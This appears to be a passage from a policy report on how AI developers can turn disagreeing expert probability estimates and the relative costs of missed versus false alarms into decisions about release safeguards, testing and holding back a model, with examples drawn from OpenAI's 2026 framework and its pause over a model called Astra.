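A developer can run more tests before deciding, and the cost ratio helps show whether the delay is worthwhile.

Suppose the experts' mean probability that the model crosses the threshold is 30%, and a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. With the cost of a false alarm as the unit, adding safeguards now has an expected cost of 0.7 and an ordinary release has one of 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, so the developer would add safeguards. Perfect information would let it always choose correctly and reduce the expected cost to zero, so that information is worth up to 0.7. If a false alarm costs $100 million, the developer should not pay more than $70 million for further testing, including the cost of delay, however good the tests are.

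Real tests make mistakes. Kohn's formula for the expected cost of testing first, in this report's terms, is:

p × (chance the test misses) × M + (1 − p) × (chance of a false positive) × F + (cost of the test)

Suppose a retest detects 90% of models over the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those under it, and its expense and delay are together as bad as 0.2 false alarms. If the model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold, the expected loss from testing first is 0.09 from missed detections, 0.07 from false alarms and 0.2 from the retest itself, or 0.36 in total. That is about half the expected loss from adding safeguards immediately.

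Testing is worthwhile only within a range of probabilities, as *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) showed for doctors. If the probability of illness is below the range, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above the range, the doctor should treat without testing. For the retest just described, the range is about 11% to 58%.

The mean, the log-odds pool, the median and both weighted averages fall within that range. A developer using any of them would run the test, even though the five figures lead to different verdicts without it. The result would probably also settle the go or no-go decision, whichever of the five the developer used. A positive result would raise the figures to between 61% and 89%, above the 25% cutoff, and a negative one would lower them to between 2% and 9%, below it.

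A developer that uses the mean should decide whether experts will revise their own estimates after the test. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* points out that updating a linear pool, such as the mean, on new evidence usually gives a different result from pooling the updated opinions. After a negative test, updating the panel's mean gives 4.5%. If each expert updates and the developer then averages, the result is 10.3%, because the most alarmed expert's estimate falls only to 50%. With a cost ratio of 9 and a cutoff of 10%, the order of updating and averaging would change the decision. The log-odds pool gives 3.5% in either order.

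### Decisions with more than two options

The choice between ordinary release and safeguards leaves out the option of holding the model back. Suppose the costs of the three options, in units of one needless set of safeguards, are:

| Option | Cost if the model is under | Cost if it is over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 0 | 5 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 1 | 2 |
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |

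Moving from an ordinary release to stronger safeguards adds a loss of 1 if the model is under the threshold and prevents a loss of 3 if it is over, so the cutoff is again 25%. Moving from safeguards to a hold adds a further loss of 3 if the model is under and prevents a further loss of 2 if it is over, so the cutoff is 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%.

If the developer could choose only between a full hold and an ordinary release, the cutoff for a hold would be 4 / (4 + 5), or 44%. The mean of 30% would then lead to release, and the weighted average of 48% would lead to a hold. When the developer can also release with safeguards, both figures lead to that option. A middle option can therefore make the choice of rule matter less, although the median of 15% would still lead to an ordinary release.

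OpenAI's response to Astra in 2026 was graded in this way. In August, it paused part of its development and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence for these steps as "preliminary". After restarting its large training run, OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

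The least expensive steps should have the lowest cutoffs. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. That preparation wastes little if the model turns out to be below the threshold. "Likely" may be too high a bar. If the loss from being caught unprepared would be 20 times the expense of preparing, the developer should start once the chance of crossing reaches about 5%.

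### Fixing the rule before anyone sees the estimates

Once the seven estimates are in and the cost ratio is set at 3, an executive who wants an ordinary release could argue for the median because it limits the effect of one extreme opinion. A colleague who wants safeguards could argue for the mean because it gives the alarmed experts more weight. Both arguments are reasonable, and either person could have chosen theirs to get the result they wanted. The cost ratio can be chosen the same way. Someone who had accepted the mean could still reach an ordinary release by deciding that a miss was only twice as bad as a false alarm, which would raise the cutoff to 33%.

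OpenAI's framework requires "pre-determined" scores on automated tests that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and it aims for tests with high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). But it doesn't specify how many false alarms OpenAI would accept to avoid one miss, or how probable a crossing must be for the Safety Advisory Group to find that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI could set such a rule for later models in the rewrite of the framework that it announced in August.

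The developer should specify how the rule handles rounding and ties, as well as its formula and ratio. The log-odds pool of 24.6% is below a 25% cutoff but rounds to 25%, so rounding can change the decision. The product of the averages in the two-condition example is exactly 25%, which is the cutoff when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. At that point the expected loss is the same with or without added safeguards, and adding them is the better default because the developer can remove them later.

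The decision could also change if an expert drops out. If the most alarmed of the seven withdrew, the mean would fall from 30% to 20%. With a cost ratio of 3, the developer would then proceed instead of adding safeguards, and with a ratio of 4, the two options would be tied. To prepare for a withdrawal, the developer could name substitutes in advance or keep the withdrawn expert's last estimate.

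Experts who know the rule might adjust their answers to get the verdict they want. With a cost ratio of 4, the least alarmed expert could single-handedly prevent the safeguards by answering 0.1% instead of 5%, which would lower the log-odds pool from 24.6% to 15.6%. The same answer would lower the mean by less than one percentage point. The developer could limit this by using the mean, or by giving the rule to its board committee or a regulator before the panel meets and publishing it only with the verdict.

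A fixed rule could also become outdated. If a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers would gain less from a miss, and the right cost ratio would fall. In a similar case, OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer has released such a model, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. A developer could similarly allow changes to its cost ratio only for stated reasons and before it sees the experts' estimates.

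### Whether anyone can quantify the costs

One objection is that nobody knows how much harm a miss would do. The damage might be negligible or run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could include deaths. The harm from a false alarm is also hard to estimate, since it includes flaws that go unfound because defenders don't have the model's help.

OpenAI has published one relevant figure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If Astra had been under the threshold, only part of that computing power would have been due to a false alarm, because the monitoring also covers training and tests of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High.

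But the developer doesn't need a price for either error. It needs their ratio, and often only a rough one. For the seven experts, each rule leads to safeguards once a miss is more than this many times as costly as a false alarm:

| Rule | Ratio above which the developer adds safeguards |
|---|---|
| 40% of weight on the most alarmed expert | 1.1 |
| Mean | 2.3 |
| 40% of weight on the least alarmed expert | 3.4 |
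| Log-odds pool | 3.1 |
| Median | 5.7 |

Someone who knows only that the ratio is between 6 and 600 doesn't need a more precise estimate, because all five rules lead to safeguards across that range. Above 19, even the expert who gave the model a 5% chance of being over the threshold should favour safeguards. The exact ratio matters only if it might lie between about 1 and 6. In that case, the developer's leaders could ask how many needless sets of safeguards they would accept to prevent one miss, and use their answer as the ratio.

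A developer that never states how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still implies a ratio through its choice of rule. A majority vote on whether the model is over the threshold treats the two errors as equally bad. A developer that considers a crossing ruled out only below 5% is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Either ratio may be reasonable, but people can't debate it until someone writes it down.

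The harder question is whose losses to count. Suppose a false alarm would cost a developer $200 million in lost sales. A miss would cost it $100 million in damage to its reputation, and would cost hospitals, banks and other victims $5 billion. If the developer counts only its own losses, the cutoff is 200 / (200 + 100), or 67%, and the developer would proceed under every averaging rule in the table. If it counts everyone's losses, the cutoff is about 4%, and each of the seven experts' estimates is high enough to justify safeguards. A developer therefore has a conflict of interest in setting the ratio, even if it has none in choosing the formula. This is a reason for a regulator to set the ratio.
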